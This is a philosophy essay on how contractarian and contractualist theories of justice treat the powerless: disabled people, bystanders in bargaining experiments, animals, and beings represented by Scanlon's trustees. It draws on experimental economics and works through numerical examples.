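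Insurance therefore works best for people whose disability comes later in life, as Eriksson recognizes. Van Schoelandt adds that justice as mutual advantage includes keeping contracts, so it can require insurers to pay a customer who can no longer do anything for them. The parties would have to choose the scheme behind a veil of ignorance like Rawls's for it to cover people disabled from birth, and self-interested people who know they aren't disabled would gain nothing by choosing that way.

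### Contracts built on trust

In *Justice through Trust*, Silvers and Francis (2005) argue that theorists create the problem by picturing the social contract as a bargain. They point out that American contract law did not require each side to receive something in exchange until the nineteenth century. On an older and broader understanding, people could also bind themselves to an agreement for the sake of others.

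Silvers and Francis propose to see the social contract as a project for building trust. In a bargain between two people, each has to give the other something, but in this project both can instead contribute to a climate of trust that benefits the whole community. They argue that disabled people who can't bargain can still trust and be trusted, and so can take an active part in making the agreement. They prefer this to theories of justice based on care, which they think usually treat disabled people as passive recipients.

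They also point out that not every injustice concerns the division of a surplus. In *Tennessee v. Lane*, which reached the US Supreme Court in 2004, disabled people complained that they couldn't get into the state's courtrooms. Officials had jailed one man who used a wheelchair when he failed to crawl back upstairs after a recess, and county officials had stood by laughing. He needed access to the court and basic respect, which a larger share of the community's income wouldn't have given him.

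Eriksson doubts that self-interested people would consider the extra trust worth what they would give up for it. Non-disabled people can be trusting too, and some disabled people are no more trusting than anyone else. If people get a share because their trust is useful, a suspicious or withdrawn person could still go without one.

Silvers and Francis can reply that this treats trust as one more thing to bargain with. They want each party to be respected as someone who makes choices, whatever the others gain from it. But then their view is closer to contractualism, because the parties already accept that they owe each other respect.

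Clark Wolf argues for making that kind of commitment openly. He objects that Hume's conditions of justice, which Rawls used to frame the choice of principles, leave out people who need lifelong care and give their claims a lower priority. Wolf would drop those conditions and treat their claim to care as a fundamental requirement of justice. This would protect the ten people in the example, but it doesn't answer the egoist who asks why he should accept an average of 70 when he could have 73.3.

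## Laboratory bargaining over a powerless person's share

An egoist may have no reason to share with people who can't contribute, but few people are complete egoists. Economists and psychologists have run experiments on how ordinary people behave when one person in a negotiation has no say. If moral concern simply follows bargaining power, people should give most to those who could hurt them badly, less to those who could hurt them a little, and nothing to those who couldn't hurt them.

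### A bystander in the ultimatum game

In *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Güth and van Damme (1993) added a powerless bystander to the ultimatum game. A proposer divides 120 points among all three people and has to give each of the others at least 5. A responder then accepts or refuses, and if he refuses, all three get nothing. Güth and van Damme recruited 216 students at the University of Tilburg, most of them in economics, and paid them privately in cash.

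The experimenters also varied what the responder could see before deciding, and all players knew which version they were playing. The table shows roughly what proposers offered once they had some practice.

| What the responder saw | Responder's share | Bystander's share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole proposal | About 40 | About 10 |
| Only his own share | About 40 | Close to 5 |
| Only the bystander's share | Nearly nothing | More than the responder's |

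The bystander was equally powerless in all three versions. She got about a twelfth of the points when the responder could see her share, and about half as much when he could see only his own. Güth and van Damme think proposers gave her the extra points because they believed responders would protect her, but responders did not. *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games* (Kagel and Wolfe, 2000) quotes Güth and van Damme's remark that not one refusal "can be attributed to a low share for the dummy", meaning the bystander.

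In the third version, proposers used the bystander's share to look generous while they gave the responder almost nothing. Responders seem to have noticed. Half the students played all three versions in turn. They refused one proposal when they could see everything, three when they could see only their own share, and 18 when they could see only the bystander's. Güth and van Damme doubt that these responders were acting on the bystander's behalf. They refused both high and low shares for the bystander, apparently because either could hide a bad offer to themselves.

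Güth and van Damme conclude that proposers did not care about fairness for its own sake, and that fairness is a norm people follow when someone can check. Binmore similarly holds that foragers shared meat because their neighbours were watching.

But proposers took time to become this selfish. Schwaninger (2021), in *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, notes that proposers and responders mostly agreed on an equal three-way split in the early rounds, and that a 2007 study found the same with people outside the laboratory. Proposers seem to have started with a norm of including the bystander, then learned that nobody would enforce it.

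Kagel and Wolfe tested responders' indifference more directly, with 117 people at two universities in Pittsburgh. A proposer divided $15 among three people, and one of the other two, chosen at random, could refuse the division. A refusal left the proposer and the responder with nothing but gave the third person a consolation prize of $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session. Responders who cared about the third person should have refused more readily when the prize was $12, while those who hated seeing the third person get ahead should have refused less readily.

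Responders refused 21% of offers when there was no prize and about 20% when the prize was $12. The two motives could have cancelled out, but a simpler explanation is that responders were thinking about the proposer and their own share. They refused 80% of offers below $2.50 and 12% of higher ones.

People pay more attention to a third person in some designs. Riedl and Výrašteková (2002), in *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, let both responders refuse the proposer's offer. About half the responders considered only their own share. The rest also considered the other responder's share, but they didn't all want her to have more. Some refused offers that gave her too little, and others refused offers that gave her too much.

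### Two fair people and a third who gets nothing

The proposer in an ultimatum game has the advantage of making the only offer. Schwaninger removed this advantage by letting two people freely exchange offers, without talking, on how to divide money between themselves and a powerless third person. If the two didn't agree, all three got nothing.

In most agreements, the third person got either nothing or exactly a third. When she got anything, the two bargainers kept equal amounts 94% of the time. A bargainer who readily shared with her when paired with one partner might give her nothing when paired with another.

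A dislike of inequality can explain this. Schwaninger uses a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which for three people is

utility = own share − (*β*/2) × (total lead over the others) − (*α*/2) × (total shortfall behind the others),

where *β* measures how much a person dislikes being ahead and *α*, which is at least as large, how much she dislikes being behind. Someone with this utility who decided alone would split everything equally if *β* were above 2/3 and keep it all if *β* were below 2/3.

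Now suppose Rose and Bill have to agree, and they reach the Nash solution measured in these utilities. They always keep equal amounts. The third person gets a full third if

*β*(Rose) + *β*(Bill) ≥ 4/3,

and nothing if

*β*(Rose) + *β*(Bill) ≤ 1 + (3/4) × *β*(Rose) × *β*(Bill).

If the sum of Rose's and Bill's *β* values falls between the two thresholds, the third person gets a smaller share. Suppose Rose's *β* is 0.9, so she would share equally if she decided alone. If Bill's is 0.5, the sum is 1.4 and the third person gets a third, even though Bill alone would have given her nothing. If Bill's is 0.2, the sum is 1.1, which is below the second threshold of 1.135, and the third person gets nothing.

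In the second case, Rose could still give away some of her own half. For each unit she gave, she would lose 1 and gain 0.9 from narrowing her lead over the third person by 2. But she would also fall one unit behind Bill and lose at least another 0.45 from that, so she keeps her half. Here, the stubbornness that helped Torsell's fair-minded players works against the third person, who isn't a partner.

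Having to agree seems to be part of the problem. Schwaninger describes an experiment by Panchanathan and colleagues in which two dictators could each give to the same recipient. When they chose independently, 51% ignored what the other gave, 36% gave more to make up for the other's selfishness, and only 13% gave more when the other did. When they could talk and had to keep their word, they kept equal amounts in 75% of agreements. A powerless person may therefore do better with two separate donors than with two people who negotiate over her share, because a generous donor can give without waiting for the other to agree.

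### Less from having a little power than from having none

In *Less power or powerless?* (2008), the psychologist Michel Handgraaf and colleagues studied a powerless person who faces the decision-maker alone. They modified the ultimatum game to vary how much the person making the offer would lose if the recipient refused it. Suppose Rose is dividing 10 units with Bill. If he refuses, she could lose everything she had kept, only a small part of it, or nothing.

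Offers fell as the recipient's power shrank, which a bargaining theory would predict. But recipients with no power at all were offered more than those with a weak threat.

Handgraaf and colleagues attribute this to a change in how people see the situation. As long as Bill can do Rose some harm, she treats him as an opponent and works out how little he will accept. Once he can do nothing, his share depends entirely on her, so she feels responsible for him. Their analysis supports this account, since feelings of social responsibility statistically explained the higher offers to powerless recipients.

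Recipients did not anticipate this. They expected to get more when they had more power, and they especially wanted to avoid having none. If Bill could choose, he would keep his small threat even though it was costing him money.

Other evidence fits the first half of the pattern, in which offers follow power. In *Power and deception in ultimatum bargaining*, people made higher offers when they were in the weaker position. Weaker recipients were more likely to lie to get a better offer because they worried about getting a low one. Lying gives a weak bargainer some influence, but it also gives the other side a reason to keep seeing him as an opponent.

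Some people even give power away. In *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games*, Shor (2009) let proposers decide first whether the other player could refuse their offer. A majority allowed it. Self-interest doesn't easily explain this choice, and neither does a wish for fair shares, because a proposer who kept full control could still have offered half. These proposers seem to have thought that the other person ought to have a say.

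### What dictators give

The recipient in a dictator game can't refuse the offer, so fear of refusal can't explain a gift. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis covered 616 experimental treatments from 131 papers. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* reports that the meta-analysis found dictators gave away 28% of their money on average and gave something in about 64% of roughly 20,000 individual decisions.

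These averages combine very different people, so a powerless person's share depends heavily on which dictator she is paired with. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, compare two early studies. In one, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 60% gave something but less than half, and 20% gave half. In the other, the figures were 40%, 20% and 40%. Almost nobody gave more than half in either study.

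Being an outsider seems to matter less than being powerless, at least in mild laboratory versions of both. In *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games*, people divided £9 with members of their own group and another group.

| | Own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| **Recipient can refuse** | £4.73 | £4.55 |
| **Recipient has no say** | £3.95 | £3.77 |

Being in the other group cost a recipient 18p in both games, although the difference was statistically significant only when the recipient could refuse. Being unable to refuse cost a recipient 78p, more than four times as much.

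Goerg, Güth and colleagues (2008), in *Distributive fairness in an intercultural ultimatum game*, also found little sign of discrimination. People played a three-person ultimatum game, with one person as a bystander, with others from the same place, from other regions or from other countries. Proposers were more selfish in some places than in others, but they didn't treat the other players noticeably differently based on where those players came from. Laboratory groups feel little of the hostility that real groups can, so these results may understate how badly people treat outsiders they dislike.

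Beliefs about who deserves the money can change the division too. Goerg and colleagues suggest that some people share because they don't feel entitled to exploit an advantage they got by luck. Schwaninger notes that two bargainers usually split money equally but can divide it unequally when one has a prior claim to it. Experimenters have found that people are less willing to redistribute when those with power earned it by effort. This gives the powerful a motive to believe that they earned their position and that the powerless have earned nothing, much like the temptation Hume saw among Europeans in the Americas.

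### Why the bystander did so badly

If a person's complete powerlessness makes others feel responsible for them, Güth and van Damme's bystander should have received more. The most likely explanation is that the proposer, unlike a dictator, had to bargain for a responder's agreement. Whatever the proposer gave the bystander came out of what was left after paying the responder. The proposer could also feel less to blame for the division because the responder had agreed to it.

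Taking away the responder's power to refuse in the three-person game could test this explanation. If it is right, the bystander's share should go up, even though her own position hasn't changed. Practice may also be part of the explanation, since Güth and van Damme's proposers played six or nine rounds and grew greedier over time.

Güth and van Damme's results are good evidence that when people bargain, their concern for others depends on how much power those others have. Proposers paid the responder for his consent, but only when he could see what he was getting. Handgraaf's powerless recipients received higher offers, which counts against the idea that all moral concern works this way, because someone who cared only about what others could do to her would give least to a person who could do nothing.

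Hume's distinction between humanity and justice is consistent with both results. Rose's feeling of responsibility for a powerless Bill looks much like humanity, and her calculation of what a slightly stronger Bill will accept looks like the bargaining from which contractarians derive justice. But Hume didn't predict that people could have enough power to lose others' sympathy without having enough to get a good bargain.

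If that happens outside the laboratory, a small increase in a weak group's power could leave it worse off for a while. That wouldn't justify keeping anyone powerless. In the £9 study, recipients who could fully refuse got more than those who couldn't, and a gift that depends on the giver's sense of responsibility can end if the giver stops feeling responsible.

### Small stakes and temporary powerlessness

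The first set of findings has held up fairly well. Besides Kagel and Wolfe, Riedl and Výrašteková cite two other experiments in which people neglected a third party. In one, proposers readily excluded one of two possible responders when it paid them to, and the remaining responder didn't punish them. Experiments that compare only full power to refuse with no power can't test Handgraaf's finding that offers were lowest when the responder had a little power.

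Most of these experiments involved students and small sums, which probably makes people look more generous than they would be with more to lose. Güth and van Damme report that proposers gave less when they had more experience or stronger financial incentives. Goerg and colleagues also mention an earlier bargaining study in which people who responded over the internet were more selfish than those who responded by post or fax.

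Dictators may also be generous because they know the experimenter will see what they did. In *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (van Damme, Binmore and colleagues, 2014), van Damme writes that people behave differently when someone is watching. He finds persuasive Adam Smith's view that a person may treat others fairly partly to be seen as fair and partly to think well of himself. The desire to think well of himself could still protect a powerless person when nobody is watching, unless the powerful person finds a way to feel good about giving her nothing.

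Powerlessness in the laboratory is also unusually mild. The bystander is typically another student who drew a bad role, and she is powerless only until the session ends. The proposer can easily imagine having drawn that role, much as Vanderschraaf's providers can imagine being ill next year. These experiments are therefore better evidence about how people treat equals who are temporarily powerless than about how they treat someone who was never able to refuse anything.

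## Animals and the contract

Animals are the clearest case of beings that could never refuse an agreement. A pig can suffer, but it can't agree to a rule or make anyone regret breaking one. This is why animals "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality", as Gauthier writes in *Morals by Agreement* (p. 268).

Hobbes had already written that "to make covenants with brute beasts is impossible", because they don't understand our speech. But Hume's powerless creatures could understand an agreement and were still left out of it. Animals also lack bargaining power, since humans get meat, labour and experimental subjects from them by force, and they have nothing better to offer in return for being left alone.

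The Lockean proviso forbids bettering oneself by worsening another's position, as a hunter does when he shoots a deer. But a selfish person accepts the proviso mainly to keep others willing to deal with her, so she has little reason to apply it to deer, which cannot make deals.

Defenders of animals have kept trying to fit them into the contract anyway. One reason, which Garner (2012) gives in *Much Ado About Nothing*, is that if a contract theory protected animals, the case for protecting them would no longer rest only on utilitarianism and theories of animal rights. The attempts differ in how much of Gauthier's bargain they keep, and in whether anyone has to care about animals before the bargaining starts.

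### Cruelty as a sign of character

The most cautious approach leaves animals outside the agreement and protects them for the sake of humans. The philosopher Peter Carruthers develops this approach in *The Animals Issue* (1992). He is a contractualist who draws on Rawls and Scanlon, but most of his reasons appeal to what people want for themselves, so a contractarian can use them too.

In the chapter *Contractualism and Animals*, Carruthers starts with property. If Bill owns a dog, Rose may not kill it, just as she may not burn his car. Purely selfish agents would agree to this because each wants to keep what they own. But the rule doesn't protect wild animals or stop Bill from harming his own dog.

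Carruthers then considers people who love animals. The owner of a beautiful old building may have a duty not to deface it because other people care about it, and similarly, people may have a duty not to distress animal lovers by hurting animals. He thinks this duty rules out beating a dog in the street but not factory farming, which happens out of sight. He replies "If it upsets you, don't think about it" to anyone upset by the thought of factory farming.

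Carruthers admits that this account is incomplete. He imagines an astronaut, Astrid, who has left the solar system for good with a cat and the *Mona Lisa*. He is prepared to say that she does nothing wrong if she gets bored and uses the painting as a dartboard, but using the cat would surely be wrong, even though nobody else will ever know.

A later chapter, *Contractualism and Character*, explains the difference by what the act reveals about Astrid. A rule that everybody must help everyone in need would be absurd. If Bill's wallet were stolen and everyone gave him the bus fare home, he would get far more money than he needed. Carruthers thinks rational agents would instead agree to develop a general readiness to help, which includes sympathy for suffering. They want this sympathy from each other, and it extends to animals as a side effect. Astrid throws darts at a cat for fun, so she evidently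 lacks it. She has failed to become the kind of person everyone agreed to try to be, even if she never meets another human.

Self-interested agents could get this far without valuing animals, provided that they were capable of sympathy and that cruelty to animals tended to go with cruelty to people. Carruthers thinks this connection is fairly weak, since a brutal butcher can be a loving parent. Farmhands and technicians who test detergents on animals are earning a living, so their work needn't show that they are cruel. Painless killing needn't show cruelty either, because he thinks animals have no long-term plans that death would cut short. And in a society where people slowly strangled dogs to make the meat taste better, doing so might reveal nothing about how they felt towards humans. He concludes that contractualism gives no support to people who want more protection for animals.

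David Boonin-Vail, in *Contractarianism Gone Wild* (1994), replies that Carruthers's reasons would also make factory farming wrong. If the distress of animal lovers counts, it counts whether they see the suffering or only know about it. Someone behind a veil of ignorance doesn't know whether she will be an animal lover. She would rather risk losing cheap meat than being deeply distressed, so she would agree to condemn the farms.

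The argument from character also goes further than Carruthers wants. Farmhands may need a job, but Boonin-Vail points out that the people choosing the rules can also choose which jobs there should be, and most workers would be just as happy to earn their living another way. Shoppers have even less of an excuse, because someone who buys meat lasagna instead of vegetable lasagna is paying other people to cause pain for a small increase in her own pleasure.

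This seems right about motives. If hurting an animal for a trivial motive is cruel, a shopper's motive is trivial enough to count. Carruthers can still reply that indifference to farm animals doesn't make people more dangerous to humans, so self-interested contractors have no reason to object to it. But this reply would also excuse Astrid if she came from a society where people tortured cats for fun but were kind to each other.

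The argument from distress is harder for a contractarian to use, because Gauthier's bargainers know their own tastes. Suppose factory farming is worth 10 units to each person who doesn't mind it and costs each animal lover 30, and the animal lovers can compensate the others for a ban. If a share *f* of the population are animal lovers, a ban can benefit everyone only when

30*f* > 10(1 − *f*),

which means that *f* must be more than a quarter. If fewer people than that love animals, the farms stay open. The suffering of the animals themselves isn't on either side of the inequality.

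Carruthers gives full moral standing to infants and other humans who aren't rational agents. He argues that unscrupulous people would abuse any line drawn between one human and another, whereas the line between humans and other species is clear. He also thinks parents couldn't live with a rule that treated their children as property. Boonin-Vail answers that on this view infants have standing because it is useful for people to believe they do. Carruthers also wants people to be kind to animals for the animals' own sake, because people with that disposition treat each other better. If usefulness is enough to give infants standing, it should be enough for animals too.

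### Bill's dog

Cohen (2008), in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, argues that contractors could agree to owe duties to some animals themselves, and not only duties to other people about those animals. He builds on a distinction by Christopher Morris. Beings who can agree to restrain themselves in return for others' restraint have primary moral standing, and they can give secondary standing to beings that can't make such an agreement. Suppose Bill will deal with Rose only if she accepts duties to his dog. If she wants the deal enough, she will accept, and will then have duties to the dog as well as to Bill. Cohen thinks infants can have standing in the same way.

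He contrasts this with the Gila monster, a lizard whose saliva contains compounds useful for treating diabetes. People might agree not to destroy these lizards without good reason, but they could owe this duty only to each other.

Gauthier's assumption that bargainers take no interest in each other's interests doesn't seem to rule out Bill's demand, because the dog isn't one of the bargainers. But Bill has to give up part of his share to get it. Suppose he and Rose can produce 100 units together and would normally split them equally. A rule protecting his dog would leave her 10 units worse off, and it is worth 30 to him. With the rule, the deal is worth 120 in total, so an equal division of the gains gives each of them 60. To reach this, Rose takes 70 of the 100 units, and Bill takes 30 and gets the rule. Because he cares about the dog, he ends up with 20 fewer units, which is the kind of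 loss Dimock warned about.

If the rule were worth only 5 to Bill, he and Rose would do better without it. The dog would suffer just as much as before but have no protection. Julia Tanner made a similar objection to secondary standing in 2013, calling it counterintuitive and fragile even if the duties are owed to the animal. A pet has this standing because someone with bargaining power happens to love it, so a stray that nobody loves has none.

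It is also unclear how far the duties are owed to the dog. If Bill got tired of it and told Rose she could do what she liked with it, she would have no selfish reason to refuse. A duty that Bill can cancel looks more like a duty to Bill. A contractarian could reply that Bill might insist on terms he can't cancel later, as parents sometimes do when they put money in trust for a child. That would protect his own dog for longer, but it wouldn't help the stray.

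Cohen accepts some of this. He expects the agreement to favour humans and says its terms can change as people or their circumstances change. The demands of an animal's advocates may also carry too little weight to secure a rule. Rose can be completely selfish and still accept duties to Bill's dog, but the dog gets this secondary standing only if somebody cares about it.

### Animals that earn their keep

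Cohen sees little convincing evidence that animals can agree to mutual restraint with humans. He knows of one argument that many of them can, Chris Tucker and Chris MacDonald's "Beastly Contractarianism" (2004). If some animals are parties to the bargain in practice, their moral standing doesn't depend on anyone loving them.

A detailed version of this proposal gives an animal rights if it meets three conditions:

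1. It changes its behaviour in response to how people treat it.
2. It can impose costs on people who treat it badly, which includes withholding benefits.
3. Those costs are greater than what people gain by treating it badly.

Many dogs meet all three conditions. An abused dog may withdraw its affection, stop guarding the house or bite a child. Mosquitoes fail the first condition because they can't accept a deal, even though a person might happily give them other food if they stopped biting. Bees may once have met the third, but they lost their rights when people found ways to avoid their stings.

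On this proposal, cows get rights to food, health care and protection from predators, because people can't get milk or good meat from neglected cows. Squirrels provide nothing that they could withhold, so they get no rights. Bears get none either, because they are dangerous and treating them well won't make them less dangerous. If medical experiments on dogs are valuable enough, the dogs used in them lose the rights that other dogs have.

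Purely self-interested agents could reach these rules, but it is hard to see what the cow gains from them. Her owner would feed her anyway, for the same reason he puts oil in his tractor. In a drought he might do better to let her starve, and her right to food would then disappear. She has no right to her life, because her meat is part of what she contributes. She also doesn't seem to meet the first condition, because she can't offer to produce more milk in return for better terms. When she is underfed, she gives less because her body can't produce more.

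Suppose a hen in a comfortable barn lays eggs worth 100 units a year and costs 40 to keep. In a cramped cage, she lays eggs worth 90 and costs 10. The farmer makes 60 from the barn and 80 from the cage, so he chooses the cage. He would choose the barn only if the eggs from the cage were worth less than 70. The hen contributes a great deal in either place, but she can't refuse to lay, so her contribution gives her no bargaining power. The same reasoning would give an enslaved worker a right to enough food to keep working and very little else.

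### Choosing without knowing one's species

Rawls's veil of ignorance hides people's talents and social class, and being born human is a matter of luck too. In 1983 the philosopher Tom Regan argued that if the people behind the veil don't know such basic facts about themselves, there is no good reason for them to know their species.

Mark Rowlands, in *Animal Rights*, uses this idea to give animals a place in the contract. Rebekah Humphreys (2008), in *On the Incoherence of the Exclusion of Non-Human Beings*, explains that his contractors only have to reason without relying on the knowledge that they are human. They don't have to become disembodied spirits or imagine what it is like to be a pig. Rowlands thinks people would suffer far less from giving up meat than farm animals suffer in its production. Someone who might be either a person or a farm animal would therefore choose widespread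 vegetarianism and funding for research that doesn't use animals.

Suppose meat gives a person 5 units of pleasure and costs an animal 100 units of suffering. Someone who has a chance *p* of being the animal would do better to ban meat if

100*p* > 5(1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is more than 1 in 21. A person doesn't have to love animals to make this choice. She only has to be unsure whether she is one.

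Humphreys sympathizes with the aim but finds the idea of choosers with no definite species "barely coherent". She asks how someone can choose rationally while imagining that they aren't rational. But people seem to do something close to this when they leave instructions for their care in case they get dementia, because they are deciding how others should treat them once they can no longer reason.

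Carruthers has a better objection. Contractualists describe morality as something rational agents construct so that they can live together and justify themselves to each other. He argues that if the contract gives pigs the same protection as people, it no longer explains where morality comes from or why anyone should care about it. He objects similarly to appointing representatives to speak for animals, since nobody would appoint them without already believing that animals count.

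In his lecture notes *Contractualism on animals (1)*, Carruthers compares species with sex. Women have a reason to reject rules that favour men, so Scanlon's test can explain why a person's sex shouldn't affect their rights. No rational agent has the same kind of reason to reject a rule that leaves out animals. Some people would object because they love animals, but Carruthers argues that if this were enough to reject a rule, others could reject any rule that conflicted with their views on dress, sex or religion.

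Rowlands's defenders can answer that Rawls's veil already rests on a moral idea about luck, so extending the veil to species only applies that idea more consistently. A contractualist can reasonably say this, but a contractarian can't, because Rose knows that her chance of being a pig is zero. Like a healthy person asked to insure people disabled from birth, she has nothing to gain by pretending not to know. She would go behind this veil only if she already thought a pig's suffering mattered.

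### A contract for humans and concern for animals

Contract theorists can also leave the treatment of animals to a separate part of morality, as Hume did when he separated humanity from justice. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considered a more exact version of this division under the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under this view, people must maximize the total happiness of all living beings, but may not sacrifice any human for the benefit of others. They may sacrifice an animal if the benefit to people or other animals is greater than the animal's loss.

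A contractarian could keep the part about animals and use Gauthier's bargain for humans. The cage that raised the farmer's profit by 20 would be wrong if it reduced the hen's happiness by more than 20 units. Her suffering would count directly, even if no one cared about her and she couldn't threaten anyone. Self-interested agents could agree on the rules for humans, but they would have no reason to adopt the rule for hens. The farmer would have a reason to oppose it, because it would restrict what he could do with animals that the bargain had made his property.

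Many defenders of animals would object that if utilitarianism isn't good enough for humans, it shouldn't be good enough for animals. A position that applies it only to animals allows a painful experiment on a monkey that it would forbid on an infant with similar mental abilities. Nozick himself thought this position gave animals too little. But it has an advantage over attempts to include animals in the contract, because it doesn't try to derive concern for them from a bargain in which they had no part. In a 2012 article on Rawls, Garner concluded that people who want a high moral status for animals should look for a different theory.

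Even people who care about animals disagree about how much animals count. Some would forbid only pointless cruelty, and others would end all animal farming. Social contract theories usually handle such disagreements by asking what everyone could accept if they set aside the beliefs that divide them. That doesn't work well here, because one of those beliefs is about who belongs in the agreement. Any choice about whether people behind the veil of ignorance know their own species favours one side. In practice, people settle the question through politics, including laws against cruelty, and animals depend on the votes of humans who care about them.

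## Scanlon's trustees for those who cannot speak for themselves

A pig or a baby can't argue for better treatment, but someone else could argue on its behalf, as a lawyer does for a child in court. T. M. Scanlon considers this idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which made his version of contractualism the standard one. A trustee accepts or rejects principles on behalf of a being that cannot do so itself. A trustee for a powerless being would have nothing to offer or threaten in a bargain, but Scanlon's theory isn't based on bargaining.

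### Reasons in place of threats

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Nobody has to actually agree to the principles. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement, whereas he thinks morality rests on the reasons individuals have to accept or reject principles.

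Suikkanen explains in *Contractualism* how the test determines whether an act is wrong. We compare a rule that permits the act with a rule that forbids it. We work out how each person's life would go if people generally adopted each rule, then find the strongest objection any one person has to each. The act is wrong if the strongest objection to the permitting rule is more serious than the strongest objection to the forbidding rule.

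Suppose Rose has a workshop upstream from Bill's cottage. Pouring her waste into the stream saves her 5 units a year, but it poisons his drinking water, which costs him 60. Bill can't pay her to stop or force her to. Gauthier's proviso would forbid this, but Rose has little selfish reason to accept it when she doesn't need Bill's cooperation.

On Scanlon's test, Bill can object to a rule that lets Rose pour because it costs him 60, and Rose can object to a rule against pouring because it costs her 5. Her objection isn't reasonable, since the alternative would put a much greater burden on him. The answer would be the same if Bill were strong enough to burn down her workshop, because the test is based on their burdens and not on what they could do to each other.

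It also doesn't matter whether Bill complains. Suikkanen notes that Scanlon rejects a simpler test based on what people actually accept, because some people are so modest that they put up with bad treatment. People who have learned to expect little also put up with it, like the yellows who accepted 3 units out of 10.

The units are only a convenience, since Scanlon doesn't think all objections reduce to a single measure of well-being. People can object to bodily harm, to losing control over their own bodies, or to being unable to rely on what others tell them. They can also object to how a rule treats them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a rule that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. A person who does equally badly under both could still reject the racist rule because it fails to respect her.

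Scanlon calls this kind of justification interactive, because each person has to weigh her own reasons against everyone else's. He contrasts it with the views of Gauthier and the philosopher Gerald Gaus, on which other people's reasons matter to a person only if she cares about them or their actions may affect her. Gaus requires that every citizen have sufficient reason to prefer a rule to no rule on the subject. Scanlon objects that a duty to help the needy would then fail if even one person thought the needy didn't deserve help.

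### Which beings we can wrong

Bill can understand Rose's reasons and answer them, but many beings can't. In *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality*, Elmore (2021) explains that for Scanlon, we can wrong a being only if it makes sense to justify ourselves to it. The being must have what Scanlon calls judgment-sensitive attitudes, which a person can be asked to give reasons for, such as beliefs, intentions, hopes and fears. A cow can feel pain, and things can go well or badly for it, but it can't weigh a justification.

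Newborn babies can't judge principles, and some severely disabled people will never be able to, but Scanlon still includes them. He says that infants are not a separate kind of creature from the adults they normally become. For people who never develop the capacity to assess reasons, he argues that their being born to humans gives us a strong reason to treat them as having the same status. We should ask what they could reasonably reject if they were able to judge principles, and a trustee answers on their behalf.

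Scanlon allows that a contractualist could give animals trustees too, but he prefers to distinguish two senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the wide sense if there is any serious moral objection to it, and wrong in the narrow sense if it violates what we owe to someone. Torturing a cat is wrong in the wide sense because pain is bad, but on this view it doesn't wrong the cat. Scanlon admits that this can seem inadequate, and that torture may seem like something for which we should "feel guilty to the animal itself".

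Elmore finds two reasons in the book for this choice. The first is that an animal's trustee could object only to pain, which the wide sense already covers. The second is that even humans who can't reason have a significantly different moral status from animals.

A trustee could change more than the first reason suggests. If a hen had one, her suffering in a cramped cage would be a personal reason to reject a rule allowing such cages. Without one, it is an impersonal reason, like the value of the Grand Canyon. Elmore explains that someone who wants to live in a way that respects animals can reject a rule that would prevent this, but she can't reject a rule merely because it lets other people ignore animals. A farmer who uses the cages may therefore be acting wrongly in the wide sense without violating any duty to the hen. How seriously wrong his action is depends on the wider part of morality.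 Scanlon says he has no account of that part, though he doesn't believe utilitarianism is the right one.

Scanlon also concedes that limiting his theory to one part of morality risks making it trivial, as Parfit suggested. Any theory looks better if its hard cases can be left to another theory. In the 2025 paper, he replies that the limit reflects a real difference, because only rational beings can live together on terms they can justify to each other. He thinks it would be a strain to fit our relations with animals into that form. Read strictly, though, this reply would also exclude humans who never become rational, whom his book included.

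### A trustee at work

Suppose May has a severe cognitive disability and lives in a care home. She enjoys music and company, but she can't understand a rule or judge whether it is fair. The managers propose to let staff sedate restless residents every night so that one worker can do the work of two.

May's trustee has to ask what living under this rule would be like for her. A single dose might do little harm, but the rule allows one every night, and small harms can add up to a serious burden. May would be too drowsy to enjoy most of her mornings, would fall more often, and would lose much of her control over her body.

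The trustee can't object that sedation is wrong or violates May's rights, because the test is meant to explain what makes an act wrong. She can't add the other residents' burdens to May's either, since each objection must come from one person's life. If the trustee loves May, her own distress is a separate and usually weaker objection.

Without the rule, each worker has to do one extra night shift a month and each taxpayer pays an extra $2 a year. The workers have the stronger objection, but an extra shift is a much smaller burden than losing most of one's mornings. The trustee can therefore reasonably reject the rule. A rule that allowed sedation only when the resident's own health required it would probably pass.

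The trustee doesn't have a veto. Suppose that on some nights May attacks the staff, and a sedative is the only way to prevent serious injuries. A worker could then reasonably reject a rule that forbade it on those nights, and the trustee would have to withdraw her objection.

The taxpayers raise a harder problem, because if there are a million of them, the extra $2 each comes to $2 million a year. In 1998 Scanlon compared objections one at a time, so the number of taxpayers made no difference. He now thinks this was a mistake, because it allowed a rescuer to save one stranger instead of five. On his revised view, anyone who rejects a principle must consider the reasons of everyone on the other side, and those reasons can add up.

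Even so, many savings of $2 presumably don't add up to outweigh May's mornings. Scanlon discusses a similar case, in which a technician at a television station is in great pain and relieving it would interrupt a match that many people are watching. He argues that the viewers' enjoyment isn't relevant to the decision, so it doesn't add up, however many of them there are. But if the $2 million would otherwise pay for other patients' medicine, those patients' reasons would clearly be relevant.

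Scanlon accepts that deciding which reasons are relevant is, broadly speaking, a moral question. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued more generally in a review of the book that applying the test always takes further value judgments about what counts as a reasonable ground for rejection. May's trustee can use the test to work out what kind of complaint to make, but someone still has to judge how serious that complaint is.

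### Who gets a trustee

Suppose the managers run a pig farm and want to sedate the pigs every night for the same reason. A pig's trustee could also complain of drowsiness and falls, and the workers would have the same objection as before. If the pig suffers as much as May does, the trustee should win again. Scanlon avoids this result only by not giving the pig a trustee.

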